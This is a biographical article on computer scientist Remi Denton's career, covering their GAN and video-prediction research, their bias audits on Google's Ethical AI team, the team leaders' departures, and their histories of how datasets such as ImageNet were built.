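# The career of Remi Denton, formerly Emily Denton, in generative modeling and AI ethics

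## Doctoral research on generating images and video, 2013 to 2018

Remi Denton is a computer scientist at Google who studies the social and cultural effects of artificial intelligence. Their doctorate was on neural networks that generate images and video, and one paper from those years, on a system named LAPGAN, helped set off the image generation research of the later 2010s. Denton published as Emily Denton until 2023. Their entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Remi Denton*, lists papers under both names that year and only under Remi Denton in 2024.

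After the doctorate, Denton joined Google. By March 2021 they were a research scientist on its Ethical AI team, according to the Mozilla Festival speaker biography *Emily Denton* (2021). There they tested models for bias and then wrote about where datasets come from. Since about 2022 they have worked more with the people AI systems depict. Denton is now a staff research scientist on Google's Technology, AI, Society, and Culture team, according to their personal web page. The publication list on Google Research's *Remi Denton* page runs to 2026.

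Denton earned a first degree in computer science and cognitive science at the University of Toronto. They then worked for five years under Rob Fergus at New York University's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, spending part of that time at Facebook AI Research and at the AI company DeepMind. Denton's thesis, *Deep Generative Models of Images and Video*, is dated September 2018. The committee consisted of Fergus, Kyunghyun Cho, Yann LeCun, Arthur Szlam and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato. A Google PhD fellowship and a fellowship from NSERC, Canada's research council for science and engineering, funded the work.

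The earliest machine-learning paper in the dblp list, *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation* (2014), is about reducing the computation needed to run convolutional networks, not about generating images or video. Denton wrote it with Wojciech Zaremba, Joan Bruna, LeCun and Fergus. Convolutional networks pass the same small filters over every part of an image, and were by then the standard tool for recognizing objects.

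Denton begins the thesis by noting that most of deep learning's successes had relied on large collections of hand-labeled data, which are slow and expensive to produce. A generative model, which learns the patterns in a collection of data and produces similar new examples, needs no labels. Denton compares it to a child drawing a cat, who must already have some idea of what makes up a cat. A network that can produce convincing new pictures should likewise have learned something about how pictures are put together. But a network could produce good pictures without learning anything useful for other tasks, so Denton also tested one of the later models on classification.

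### GANs and LAPGAN

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in 2014. It consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into a picture. The discriminator, D, takes a picture and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture is real. Both networks train on one quantity, which D's updates push up and G's updates push down:

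min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real picture and E stands for an average over many pictures. If D outputs 0.9 for real pictures and 0.1 for generated ones, the sum is about −0.21, close to its maximum of zero. If the generated pictures become so good that D outputs 0.5 for everything, the sum falls to about −1.39. The generator never receives a real picture as input. It receives only information, passed back through D, about how changing the pixels of a generated picture would change D's output.

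This worked on small, simple images such as handwritten digits. On larger photographs, training was unstable, and a generator could end up producing a very narrow set of pictures, a failure called mode collapse.

*Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, a 2015 paper with Denton and Soumith Chintala of Facebook as equal first authors, split the problem into smaller parts. It used the Laplacian pyramid, a way of storing images that dates from 1983. Building a pyramid starts with blurring a photograph and shrinking it to half its width and height. Enlarging the small copy to the original size gives a blurry image, because the fine detail is gone. Subtracting this blurry image from the original leaves a "difference image" that holds exactly the missing detail. Repeating the process on each smaller copy turns the photograph into one tiny picture and a stack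 of difference images, which can be enlarged and added together to rebuild the original exactly.

LAPGAN runs the rebuilding half of this procedure with generated difference images in place of stored ones:

Iₖ = u(Iₖ₊₁) + Gₖ(zₖ, u(Iₖ₊₁))

The level number k decreases to 0, the full-size picture. Iₖ₊₁ is the coarser picture, u doubles its width and height, and Gₖ is the generator for that level. Gₖ takes the enlarged picture and fresh random numbers zₖ and outputs a difference image. If the enlarged picture has a brightness of 120 at a pixel along a blurred roofline, and the difference image has −35 there, the new picture has 85, which makes the edge of the roof darker and sharper.

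Generating a 64×64-pixel picture takes four generators. G₃ produces an 8×8 picture, little more than a few patches of color, from random numbers alone. The system enlarges this to 16×16, which creates no new detail, and adds a 16×16 difference image from G₂ to produce the new picture. The same step with G₁ gives a 32×32 picture, and with G₀ it gives a 64×64 one. In color, the 8×8 picture consists of 192 numbers and the final one of 12,288, so nearly all of the picture comes from networks that only add plausible detail to an existing picture.

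Denton and colleagues trained each level separately. They shrank a real photograph, enlarged it again, and gave the discriminator for that level the blurry result together with either the true difference image or a generated one. They never trained a network to tell a finished LAPGAN picture from a real photograph. They acknowledged that they had given up any "global" notion of fidelity in exchange for making each step plausible. They also argued that separate training makes it much harder for the system to memorize its training pictures. One of the conference's reviewers doubted this, reasoning that a model for every scale means more parameters to memorize with.

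Fifteen volunteers judged how real the pictures looked by viewing them one at a time and clicking "real" or "generated". The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, or from one of three models trained on it. Each image appeared for one of 11 durations, from 50 to 2,000 milliseconds, and was followed by a gray screen. Across about 10,000 judgments, the volunteers took pictures for real around 40% of the time when they came from the version of LAPGAN that also received the object's class as input. The rate was 10% or less for a plain GAN and more than 90% for actual photographs.

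The gap between 10% and 40% is too wide to be noise. It is decent evidence of a difference between the two models, but much weaker evidence that people could not tell the pictures from photographs. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Deep Generative Image Models*, one reviewer pointed out that nobody knows what a person will click when a picture is out of focus or shows an animal they can't quite make out. It would have been better to show volunteers a real and a generated picture side by side and make them choose. The reviewer also asked who the volunteers were, what instructions they had received and whether they knew which model's pictures they were looking at. The reviewer thought the experiment obviously harmless but strongly advised getting an ethics board to approve it.

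A test on single pictures can't measure variety either. A generator that produced the same excellent picture of a truck every time would score very well, and so would a program that had stored some of the training photographs. To check for copying, Denton and coauthors looked up the training images closest to their samples, by several measures of closeness, and reported that these looked quite different. This rules out plain copying, but in the conference version they conceded that they could not be sure their samples covered the full range of natural images.

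The volunteers also never saw the paper's most impressive pictures, the 64×64 towers, bedrooms and church fronts. For these scenes the pyramid started one level lower, at 4×4. In the June 2015 draft, Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015) did not generate that first level, but shrank real photographs held back from training to 4×4 and let the generators add the rest. Sixteen pixels are enough to settle roughly where the sky ends and the building begins. One of the NeurIPS reviewers noticed that pictures grown from the same 4×4 start looked similar, and suggested that most of the diversity might come from that top level of the pyramid, with the later networks filling in "consistent but inflexible details". If so, much of the variety in those first scenes came from real photographs. In the thesis, Denton shows scenes grown from a 4×4 image produced by a GAN. Judged by eye, these answer the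 objection, but there is no human test of them.

The reviewers did change one of the paper's claims. The June version had also reported log-likelihoods, which measure how probable a model makes real images that it has not trained on, with higher values being better. On CIFAR-10, the plain GAN got −3,617 and LAPGAN −1,799, but Denton and colleagues had used a different estimation method for each model, and the reviewers objected. With the same method for both, the conference version has −3,617 for the GAN and −3,572 for LAPGAN, with a spread of about 350 on each figure. Denton and colleagues call the gain marginal and add that a simple bell-curve model of the pixels scores far better than either, which casts doubt on the measure. In June they had described their samples as better than those of other deep generative models both qualitatively and quantitatively, but in the conference version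 they kept only "qualitatively".

In the thesis abstract, Denton calls LAPGAN the "first to demonstrate empirically the potential of generative adversarial networks". Sharma (2023), in *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks*, calls LAPGAN "early and seminal" but names DCGAN as the first practical and scalable GAN. DCGAN, a model by Alec Radford and colleagues, has a single generator and discriminator, whereas LAPGAN has a chain of them. Radford and colleagues had complained that LAPGAN's pictures looked shaky because each model in the chain adds noise. Sharma also credits DCGAN with the first high-resolution GAN images, though Denton makes nearly the same claim for LAPGAN elsewhere in the thesis.

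It seems accurate to say that LAPGAN was the first GAN to produce believable pictures of varied natural scenes, and that DCGAN, which came out later, gave other researchers a simpler design to build on. The sentence in the abstract is too broad because Goodfellow's group had already shown that GANs could work on small images, and Denton and Chintala themselves cite a 2014 Stanford class project in which Jon Gauthier generated faces with a convolutional GAN. The idea of working from coarse to fine outlasted LAPGAN, and several of the best GANs of 2018, some of which produced 1024×1024-pixel images, used a form of it.

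In the early 2020s, diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps, replaced GANs as the usual way of generating images. Denton and Chintala had compared LAPGAN favorably with other models in 2015, including an early diffusion model. By 2022, according to dblp, Denton had co-authored *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*.

### Predicting video

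The other two models in the thesis predict the next frames of a video from the earlier ones. Like generation in general, video appealed to Denton because a network can learn something about the world without labels, in this case from the order of the frames.

DrNet, which Denton built with Vighnesh Birodkar in 2017, is based on the observation that most things in a short clip stay the same. When a man walks past a wall, for example, the wall, his coat and the light don't change, only the position of his body. DrNet has one network that encodes the "content" of a frame, another that encodes its "pose", and a third, the decoder, that turns the two codes back into a picture. During training, the content code comes from one frame and the pose code from a later frame of the same clip, and the decoder has to reproduce the later frame.

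This isn't enough by itself, because the pose code could carry everything, including the coat. Denton and Birodkar therefore added an adversary, a discriminator that receives two pose codes and outputs the probability that they come from the same clip. They trained the pose network to keep that output at 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty. Any trace of the coat in the pose code would help the discriminator match clips, so the coat has to go into the content code. Prediction then becomes much easier, because a small recurrent network only has to forecast the next few pose codes, while the content code stays as it was in the last real frame.

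Denton tested the separation of content from pose on NORB, a set of images of objects from different angles. A classifier that received only the content codes identified the object correctly 93.3% of the time. Without the adversary, this accuracy fell to 72.6%, while accuracy from the pose codes rose from 60.9% to 80.8%, which showed that information about the object's identity had leaked into the pose codes. In videos of two handwritten digits moving around a frame, DrNet's predictions stayed sharp for 500 steps, but only after Denton gave the digits different colors. The adversary had removed so much content information from the pose code that the model could not otherwise match each position to its digit.

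Denton mentions in the thesis's survey of earlier work that several groups had used the same technique to try to make classifiers' decisions fairer. They trained a discriminator to predict a person's gender or race from a classifier's internal representations, then trained the classifier to prevent the discriminator from succeeding.

DrNet predicts one future per clip, but often several are possible. A model trained on squared error that must make a single prediction does best by averaging them. Denton and Fergus built their 2018 model, SVG-LP (stochastic video generation with a learned prior), for this case. Their main example is a digit that moves in a straight line until it hits the edge of the frame and bounces off at a random speed and angle. The previous frames determine the next one until the digit reaches the edge. Because they don't determine the bounce, an ordinary predictor then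 produces a blur, roughly an average of all the possible bounces.

SVG-LP gives the predictor an extra input at every step, a short random code zₜ that stands for whatever the past frames leave open. Two networks compete, in a sense, over what this code may contain. The inference network, which exists only during training, sees the true next frame and encodes what is new in it. The prior network sees only the past frames and has to forecast the distribution from which the code will come. Training minimizes

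error in the predicted frame + β · KL(inference network's distribution ‖ prior network's distribution)

where KL measures how far the first distribution is from the second, and β sets the price of the gap. The price matters, since without it the inference network could just copy the next frame into the code. In the middle of the frame the digit's next position is no news, and the prior can make a narrow forecast. At the wall the code has to say which way the digit went, and that differs from one video to the next, so the best the prior can do is to spread its forecast wide. Once training is over, the model draws its codes from the prior. It gets nearly the same code every time while the digit is in flight, and very different codes, hence different bounces, at the wall.

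Denton tested whether the prior network's uncertainty rose when digits hit the walls. They gave it 500 videos in which different digits followed the same paths and hit the walls at the same moments, and the spread of its distribution over 100 steps rose at the collisions. This is the best evidence in the chapter, because Denton had made the dataset and knew where the uncertainty was. For a single digit, they also compared the full range of predicted bounces with the true range, and the two matched for many steps.

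The results on real video are harder to interpret. For each test clip, Denton drew 100 predictions from the model and kept the one closest to what actually happened. A predictor that makes only one guess will tend to score worse in this comparison, even if its guess is good. On videos of people walking, boxing and waving, a simpler version of the model with a fixed prior did about as well as SVG-LP, so the learned prior helped little there. On videos of a robot arm pushing objects around a table, both versions beat the leading earlier method on one standard measure of similarity. On another measure, SVG-LP led for the first few frames and then fell slightly behind, perhaps, as Denton suggests, because blurry pictures score well on that measure.

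At the end of the thesis, Denton called video prediction "far from solved" and put better evaluation methods first among its needs. The usual scores compare pixels and are a poor measure of whether a frame looks right. Denton's own alternative, used to evaluate DrNet, ran the generated clips through a classifier of human actions and covered only one aspect of quality. Denton wanted researchers to judge a model by its intended use, such as by the crispness of its frames if someone will edit the images, or the accuracy of its trajectories if a robot has to act on them. They also asked for a standard suite of video datasets, each built around a particular difficulty, for comparing models.

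## The Ethical AI team at Google and its tests of biased models

Denton probably joined Google between September 2018, the date of their thesis, and June 2019, when they had a Google address on a workshop paper with Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who led the company's Ethical AI team. The published record does not settle the date, or whether Denton joined that team immediately, since co-authors can work on different teams. Denton's undated lecture slides, *Data, Power, and AI Ethics*, list their affiliation as Google Brain, which is consistent with being on the Ethical AI team because it was part of that lab. The dated biographies that place them on the team are from March and April 2021.

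Mitchell had moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 to work on the fairness of its products. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* (2021), the team began in 2017, when two colleagues with the same interest asked her to manage them. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. Earlier that year, she and Joy Buolamwini had published Gender Shades, a study showing that commercial software that classifies a person's gender from a photo was nearly perfect on white men but often wrong about Black women.

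Both leaders reported to Samy Bengio, a manager in Google Brain, who reported to Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research. Simonite (2021) writes in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the team had about a dozen members and that its leaders persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists. Google had other groups working on responsible AI, but they had closer ties to the business. The Ethical AI team mainly did research, and it advised product teams when they would listen. For example, after a team member spoke to an engineer who worked on Gmail, its suggested replies stopped defaulting to "he" for engineers.

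### Altering faces to test a smile detector

Mitchell's first paper at Google was about detecting smiles, a topic she chose partly because people like them, but she still had to sit through rounds of meetings with lawyers about how to discuss race and gender. The June 2019 paper *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, by Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, was also about smiles. They trained a classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "Smiling", "Young" and "Heavy Makeup", and it was right 89.3% of the time.

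The usual way to look for bias is to compare error rates between groups of real photographs. This classifier labeled 19.0% of the unsmiling faces with heavy makeup as smiling, compared with 12.3% of those without. But people in heavy makeup may also differ in hair, pose or lighting, so the makeup may not be the cause of the difference. A counterfactual audit instead changes one feature of an input and checks whether the model's output changes.

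To do this with faces, Denton and colleagues used a GAN whose generator turns a list of 128 numbers, z, into a face. They trained another network to work backwards from a picture to its numbers, and applied it to 800 photographs with the makeup label and 800 without. A linear classifier then found the flat boundary that best separated the two sets of numbers. The direction at right angles to that boundary, d, is the "makeup direction". Adding d to z puts makeup on the face, and subtracting it takes makeup off. Both sets of photographs contained the same share of smiles, because otherwise adding d might also have added a smile.

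The main measure is the average change in the classifier's score f, which runs from 0 to 1:

S = E[f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

Suppose a smile classifier gives a face a score of 0.46 and the same face with makeup 0.53. The score rises by 0.07, and the classification flips to smiling because the classifier labels any score of 0.5 or higher as a smile. Increases and decreases in score cancel out in the average, so Denton and colleagues also counted the flips in each direction separately.

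The classifier was sensitive to several features that should be irrelevant. Its answer sometimes flipped when the researchers made a face look younger or added makeup or stubble, although the mouth looked the same to them. Scores changed most for faces that had started between 0.3 and 0.7, where the classifier was already unsure, so the number of wrong answers in practice would depend on how many borderline faces people gave it.

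The audit's main weakness is that its edits sometimes change more than one feature. The GAN had learned from photographs in which makeup, long hair and the absence of a beard tend to go together, so adding makeup sometimes also lengthened the hair or removed a beard. The audit is therefore good evidence that the classifier reacts to things other than smiles, but weaker evidence about which things. Denton and colleagues proposed asking people which differences they noticed between the two pictures, but left that for later.

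They decided against altering faces along CelebA's "Male" label. Doing so would have changed a bundle of features that people associate with men or women, and publishing the results risked endorsing the idea that people of each gender should look a certain way. They recommended that researchers alter only visible characteristics, and cited critics who deny that race or gender can be treated as something to change while everything else stays the same.

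*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) instead starts from a causal model, an explicit account of which attributes affect which others. For instance, aging turns hair gray, but dyeing hair gray does not make a person older. A GAN alone cannot represent this difference. Tested with this method, a classifier of "attractiveness" showed bias with respect to pale skin but not to wearing a necklace. If the causal model is correct, it makes the meaning of a change in the classifier's output clearer, but the critics of counterfactuals dispute that such a model is correct for anything bound up with race or gender.

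### Errors in compressed models

Phones often can't run a full-size neural network, so engineers compress it. One method, pruning, removes most of the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but barely reduces its accuracy. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, including Bengio and Denton, asked whom the few extra errors affected.

They trained networks to decide whether the person in a CelebA photograph is blond, with 30 networks for each level of pruning so that luck in training would not decide the result. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. False positives, people wrongly called blond, rose by 49.5% among those labeled male and by 6.3% among everyone else. These are relative changes from low starting rates. Converted into actual rates, they look like this:

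| CelebA label | False positives, full network | False positives, 95% pruned | False negatives, full network | False negatives, 95% pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male | 0.9% | 1.4% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Not male | 4.1% | 4.4% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Young | 2.6% | 2.7% | 21.4% | 28.6% |
| Not young | 3.2% | 4.3% | 24.5% | 33.1% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression maintains the overall score by doing worse on rare cases. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond people not labeled male. The age results fit this explanation, since total errors rose by 36% among older people, the smaller group, and by 21% among the young. The gender results are mixed. The 49.5% increase amounts to half a percentage point, and total errors rose by about a quarter in both groups. False negatives, blond people whom the network misses, rose more among those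 not labeled male. The full network already missed most blond men, which seems a bigger problem than the errors pruning added.

The study also offers a way to find problems without knowing anyone's age or gender. Hooker and colleagues selected images for a person to inspect when the majority answer of the pruned networks differed from that of the full networks. At 95% pruning, there were about 5,000 such images, and rare attributes were overrepresented among them. The full networks got only about half of these images right, partly because there were only two possible answers, so one of the two majorities had to be wrong.

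The amount of bias that compression adds also depends on the method used. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that networks can lose up to 90% of their weights without becoming more biased, given the right pruning method and some extra training. Networks pruned beyond that level became more biased.

### Sentences about disability

The same kind of audit is easier with text, because a researcher can change one phrase and keep everything else the same. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran, Denton and colleagues tested Perspective API, which scores the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1 to help websites moderate them. "I am a person" scored 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03, while "I am a deaf person" scored 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62.

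For a more systematic test, they took 1,000 sentences from Reddit that contained "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for people with disabilities. Guidelines from three American organizations recommend some of these phrases, such as "a person with depression", and advise against others, such as "an insane person". On average, the recommended phrases raised the toxicity score by 0.007 and the others raised it by 0.057. The increase for the recommended phrases is tiny, which suggests that the short example sentences exaggerate the effect in ordinary comments, although phrases for some kinds of disability raised the score more. Part of the increase for the other phrases may be desirable, since a moderator might well want to look at a comment that calls someone insane.

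Hutchinson and colleagues also tested BERT, a Google language model that many other systems build on. They had it complete sentences about people with and without disabilities, then used a second Google model to rate its ten most likely words for each sentence as positive or negative. BERT suggested more negative words for most of the phrases that mentioned a disability.

Hutchinson and colleagues looked for the source of the associations in a public set of online comments labeled for toxicity. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were labeled toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Words about homelessness, guns and drugs were also far more common in comments that mentioned mental illness than in other comments. These patterns are a plausible source of the bias, but the researchers did not retrain a model on different comments to see whether the bias went away.

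A score causes harm only when someone acts on it. If a website automatically deletes high-scoring comments, it will silence people with disabilities more than others, because they talk about disability more. If human moderators read every comment and use the score only to sort the queue, the bias changes how long people wait. The test can't show which of these cases applies, and it covers only the English language and American ideas of polite wording.

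*Saving Face* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Gebru, Mitchell, Buolamwini and Denton, describes how audits of commercial face recognition use sensitive data and can harm the people they are meant to protect.

### Is bias mainly in the data?

In June 2020 Gebru and Denton gave an online tutorial at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. According to AIhub's *Tutorial on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in computer vision* (2020), Gebru began with who benefits from computer vision and who is harmed by it, both speakers covered data ethics, and Denton finished with how researchers could work more responsibly. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* credits the tutorial to Gebru alone and quotes her as saying that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math". She argued that engineers also had to think about society.

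The tutorial came up in a public argument within days. On June 20 a Twitter user gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a Duke University system that uses a GAN to turn blurry faces into sharp ones, and got back an image of a white man. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a former member of Denton's thesis committee, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", as Synced (2020) reported. He wrote that PULSE had been trained on mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru told him to watch "me and Emily's tutorial" and said that he couldn't treat harms as only a matter of dataset bias. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, collected the tweets.

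LeCun then said he had never meant that data was the only cause of bias. He listed others, including a model's design, its training objective and how people deploy it, but held that data was now the main one. Engineers used to choose by hand which features of an image a system should look at, and could build in their own prejudices, whereas modern networks learn the features from raw pixels. He thought the most efficient remedy was to show the network equal numbers of examples from each category.

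Several researchers answered that rebalancing the data is itself a design choice. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that a system trained on squared error would produce mostly white faces even if its dataset covered the whole American population. This would happen through the same averaging that had blurred the bouncing digits in Denton's thesis. LeCun ended a 17-tweet thread by asking for a less emotional discussion. Many readers found this condescending towards an expert on the subject, others thought he was perfectly civil, and Gebru left the conversation.

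LeCun had a good case for blaming PULSE's bias on unbalanced data. Its developers blamed the data too, and The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room* reports that after they retrained it on more varied faces, it got a person's race right 79% to 90% of the time. The disability study also supports this explanation. The compression study, which came out that October, is harder to reconcile with his general claim, because the full and pruned networks had learned from the same photographs but still distributed their errors differently. The imbalance in the photographs probably helped determine which groups were worse off, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the bias came from the data and how much from the network.

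Gebru also raised a problem that retraining could not fix, because she was talking about harms and LeCun mostly about errors. *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision* (Gebru and Denton, 2024) sets out this argument at length, using a list of five kinds of harm from earlier work by Renee Shelby and colleagues. Representational harms come from how a system depicts or describes a group. Allocative harms deny people things like jobs or loans, and quality-of-service harms arise when a product works worse for some people than for others. Interpersonal harms include harassment with faked images, and social system harms, such as growing inequality, affect society as a whole.

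Comparing error rates between groups is a good way to find a product that works badly for some people, but it is almost no help in judging surveillance. A face recognition system that identified everyone at a protest equally well would pass such a test, and that equal accuracy would make it more useful to the police. Denton and colleagues had made a similar point in the 2019 smile paper, writing that some face analysis tasks could make injustice worse no matter how balanced the results were.

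Gebru and Denton do not reject fairness metrics, and they refer readers to a textbook on them. But they want researchers to consider other remedies too, including whistleblowing and refusing to build a system. They also call for funding that does not come from the military or multinational corporations, though Denton's affiliation on the title page is Google Research. Their examples of better work are an app that helps farmers monitor the health of their plants and a study that used satellite images to trace the effects of discriminatory policies. This broader approach has no equivalent of an error rate, so two people who can check whether a classifier makes more mistakes on older faces may still never agree on whether it should exist.

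### The departures

By the time the monograph appeared, Gebru had been gone from Google for more than three years. In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she had prepared her team. She also emailed a list for women at Google Brain, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices".

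On December 2 Kacholia replied to Gebru that Google could not meet her conditions and was accepting her resignation immediately, citing her email to the list as conduct unfit for a manager. Google has maintained that Gebru resigned, but she says that she never did and that Google fired her. Kahn (2020) reported the next day, in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, that Gebru blamed the email for her dismissal. Dean said that the paper had ignored relevant research and that its authors had submitted it too late for internal review. The authors replied that colleagues at Google had seen it beforehand, and several researchers told Bloomberg that Google had not enforced the deadline evenly.

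Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 and fired her on February 19, saying she had taken confidential documents out of the company. According to Simonite's sources, she had written a script to retrieve her notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. The day before it fired her, Google had announced that Marian Croak, a vice president, would lead most of its responsible AI work, under Dean. Bengio resigned on April 6.

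Two more members of the team, Hanna and the engineer Dylan Baker, left in February 2022 for the research institute that Gebru had founded. In *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (2022), they praised their teammates and blamed the company's leadership. Hanna accused Google of maintaining white supremacy while pretending to be neutral, and Baker wrote that employees could no longer influence the company's direction if that interfered with growth.

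Bloomberg's account of the turmoil does not mention Denton. Eight days after Bengio resigned, Denton gave a talk to students. Caltech's *A Fireside Chat with Emily Denton* (2021) introduced Denton as a senior research scientist on the Ethical AI team. They were still at Google in April 2022, when they spoke at Princeton about the datasets behind machine learning. Princeton CITP's notice for that talk, *Data, Power, and AI Ethics*, gives the same job title but names no team.

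## Studies of how datasets are made and used, 2020 to 2022

By the time LeCun and Gebru were arguing about how much bias comes from data, Denton had begun publishing on who makes datasets and how they decide what to include. Denton's main collaborator was Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the Ethical AI team until 2022. The two had already written, with other co-authors, *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), which argues that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person and so lose sight of the institutions that give racial categories their effects.

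A small group wrote most of the dataset papers. Andrew Smart and Hilary Nicole of Google and Razvan Amironesei of the University of San Francisco worked with Denton and Hanna on the history of ImageNet, the best-known image dataset. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman led a study of the papers that introduce vision datasets. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Amandalynne Paullada and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote two broader papers with Denton and Hanna. One, the survey *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), covers problems such as the use of data far from its original context and datasets that still circulate after their makers have withdrawn them.

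Denton also gave a recorded talk for Scale AI, a company that sells data labeling. Their biography there describes their research as a critical examination of the "norms, values, and work practices" behind datasets. *Lines of Sight*, an essay by Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) in the magazine *Logic*, states this view more fully. It argues that a benchmark dataset, a shared collection of data on which researchers compare their models, results from many choices that people could have made differently, though it may look like a neutral measuring instrument. The essay came out on December 20, 2020, 18 days after Google ended Gebru's employment, and a note in it still described Hanna and Denton as members of her team.

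### What a dataset genealogy asks

Denton, Hanna and colleagues set out the plan for this research in *Bringing the People Back In* (2020). They called it a genealogy, a term they took from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who traced how practices that now seem natural came about. A dataset genealogy is a critical history of how a dataset was made, what assumptions it was based on, and how it became a standard.

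To explain why a dataset needs a history, Denton and coauthors compare datasets to infrastructure, which people stop noticing when it works. Once thousands of researchers rely on a dataset, few ask why it has the categories it does. Denton and coauthors also compare datasets to the fruit fly, which became a standard laboratory animal partly because it is cheap and easy to handle. The danger is that researchers come to treat a convenient case as a substitute for something more complicated.

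The group planned to study four questions: how developers describe and justify their decisions, under what conditions the leading benchmarks came about, how a dataset becomes authoritative and how that affects research, and how the people who collect and label data work today. For the last question, they proposed to observe computer science labs in places like Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal. They also meant to interview the creators of a few important datasets and others who had worked on them. The main studies that followed relied instead on documents and usage records. These are much easier to get, but Denton and colleagues had warned that the negotiations behind a dataset often leave no record.

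### The history of ImageNet

In the mid-2000s, researchers still hand-designed most of the pattern detectors in computer vision systems. Fei-Fei Li, who joined Princeton's faculty in 2007, thought a very large set of labeled pictures would change that. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist there, introduced her to WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree. "Chair" belongs under "seat", "seat" under "furniture", and so on up to "entity". Fellbaum's group had wanted to attach one picture to each word but found the task too big. Li took over the project's name and set out to collect many pictures for every noun. Senior colleagues advised against it, and her applications for federal money failed.

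Li and her students entered the nouns into several search engines and saved the results, along with photographs from sites such as Flickr. Li later said her scripts switched IP addresses to get around the sites' blocks on automated copying. Workers then checked millions of pictures against their labels through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace for small paid tasks that Li called a "godsend".

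The 2009 version of ImageNet had over 3 million images in more than 5,000 categories, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024). *Lines of Sight* gives the first version 14 million images, which is the later total. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) puts the full collection at 21,841 categories and counts zero images of people who had consented to be in it.

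Few researchers used ImageNet at first, although Li's group handed out branded pens and keychains at a conference. In 2010 the group started an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 of the categories. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) describes how deep neural networks came to dominate the contest. The best error rate in the first two years was 25.8%. In 2012 AlexNet, the only deep neural network entered, got 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up. By 2014 nearly every entry was a deep neural network.

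For *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), Denton, Hanna and their co-authors analyzed the major texts about ImageNet's creation and impact. They found that ImageNet and other large vision datasets rest on accumulating ever more data, on "the computational construction of meaning", and on making some of the labor invisible. The quoted phrase refers roughly to the idea that a list of nouns, a search engine and enough clicks from annotators can settle what a picture shows. Li remembered Mechanical Turk as the answer to her staffing problem, which overlooks the workers' part in deciding which images matched each label.

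Texts by and about ImageNet's makers are good evidence of how they justified the project. They are also convincing about awkward facts that nobody had reason to invent, such as the tricks used to get around blocks on copying. They are weaker evidence of what Li's group thought in 2007, since people tend to make the history of a success neater than it was. They can't show how the Mechanical Turk workers understood the task.

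A history of this kind also cannot measure harm to users. Hanna and colleagues open *Lines of Sight* with the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 after its software had given her labels such as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". The connection to benchmarks is weak. Hanna and colleagues say only that Uber "most likely" evaluated the software on several internal benchmarks, and federal investigators found that the software had no provision for jaywalkers, which sounds more like a design decision than a gap in a dataset.

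ImageNet's categories for people offer more direct evidence. WordNet contains slurs, and Li's group had imported them along with the other nouns. *Excavating AI*, by Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, was a major motivation for the genealogy project. Crawford and Paglen also built a website that labeled visitors' photographs using a model trained on ImageNet data, and it labeled a Guardian journalist with an ethnic slur.

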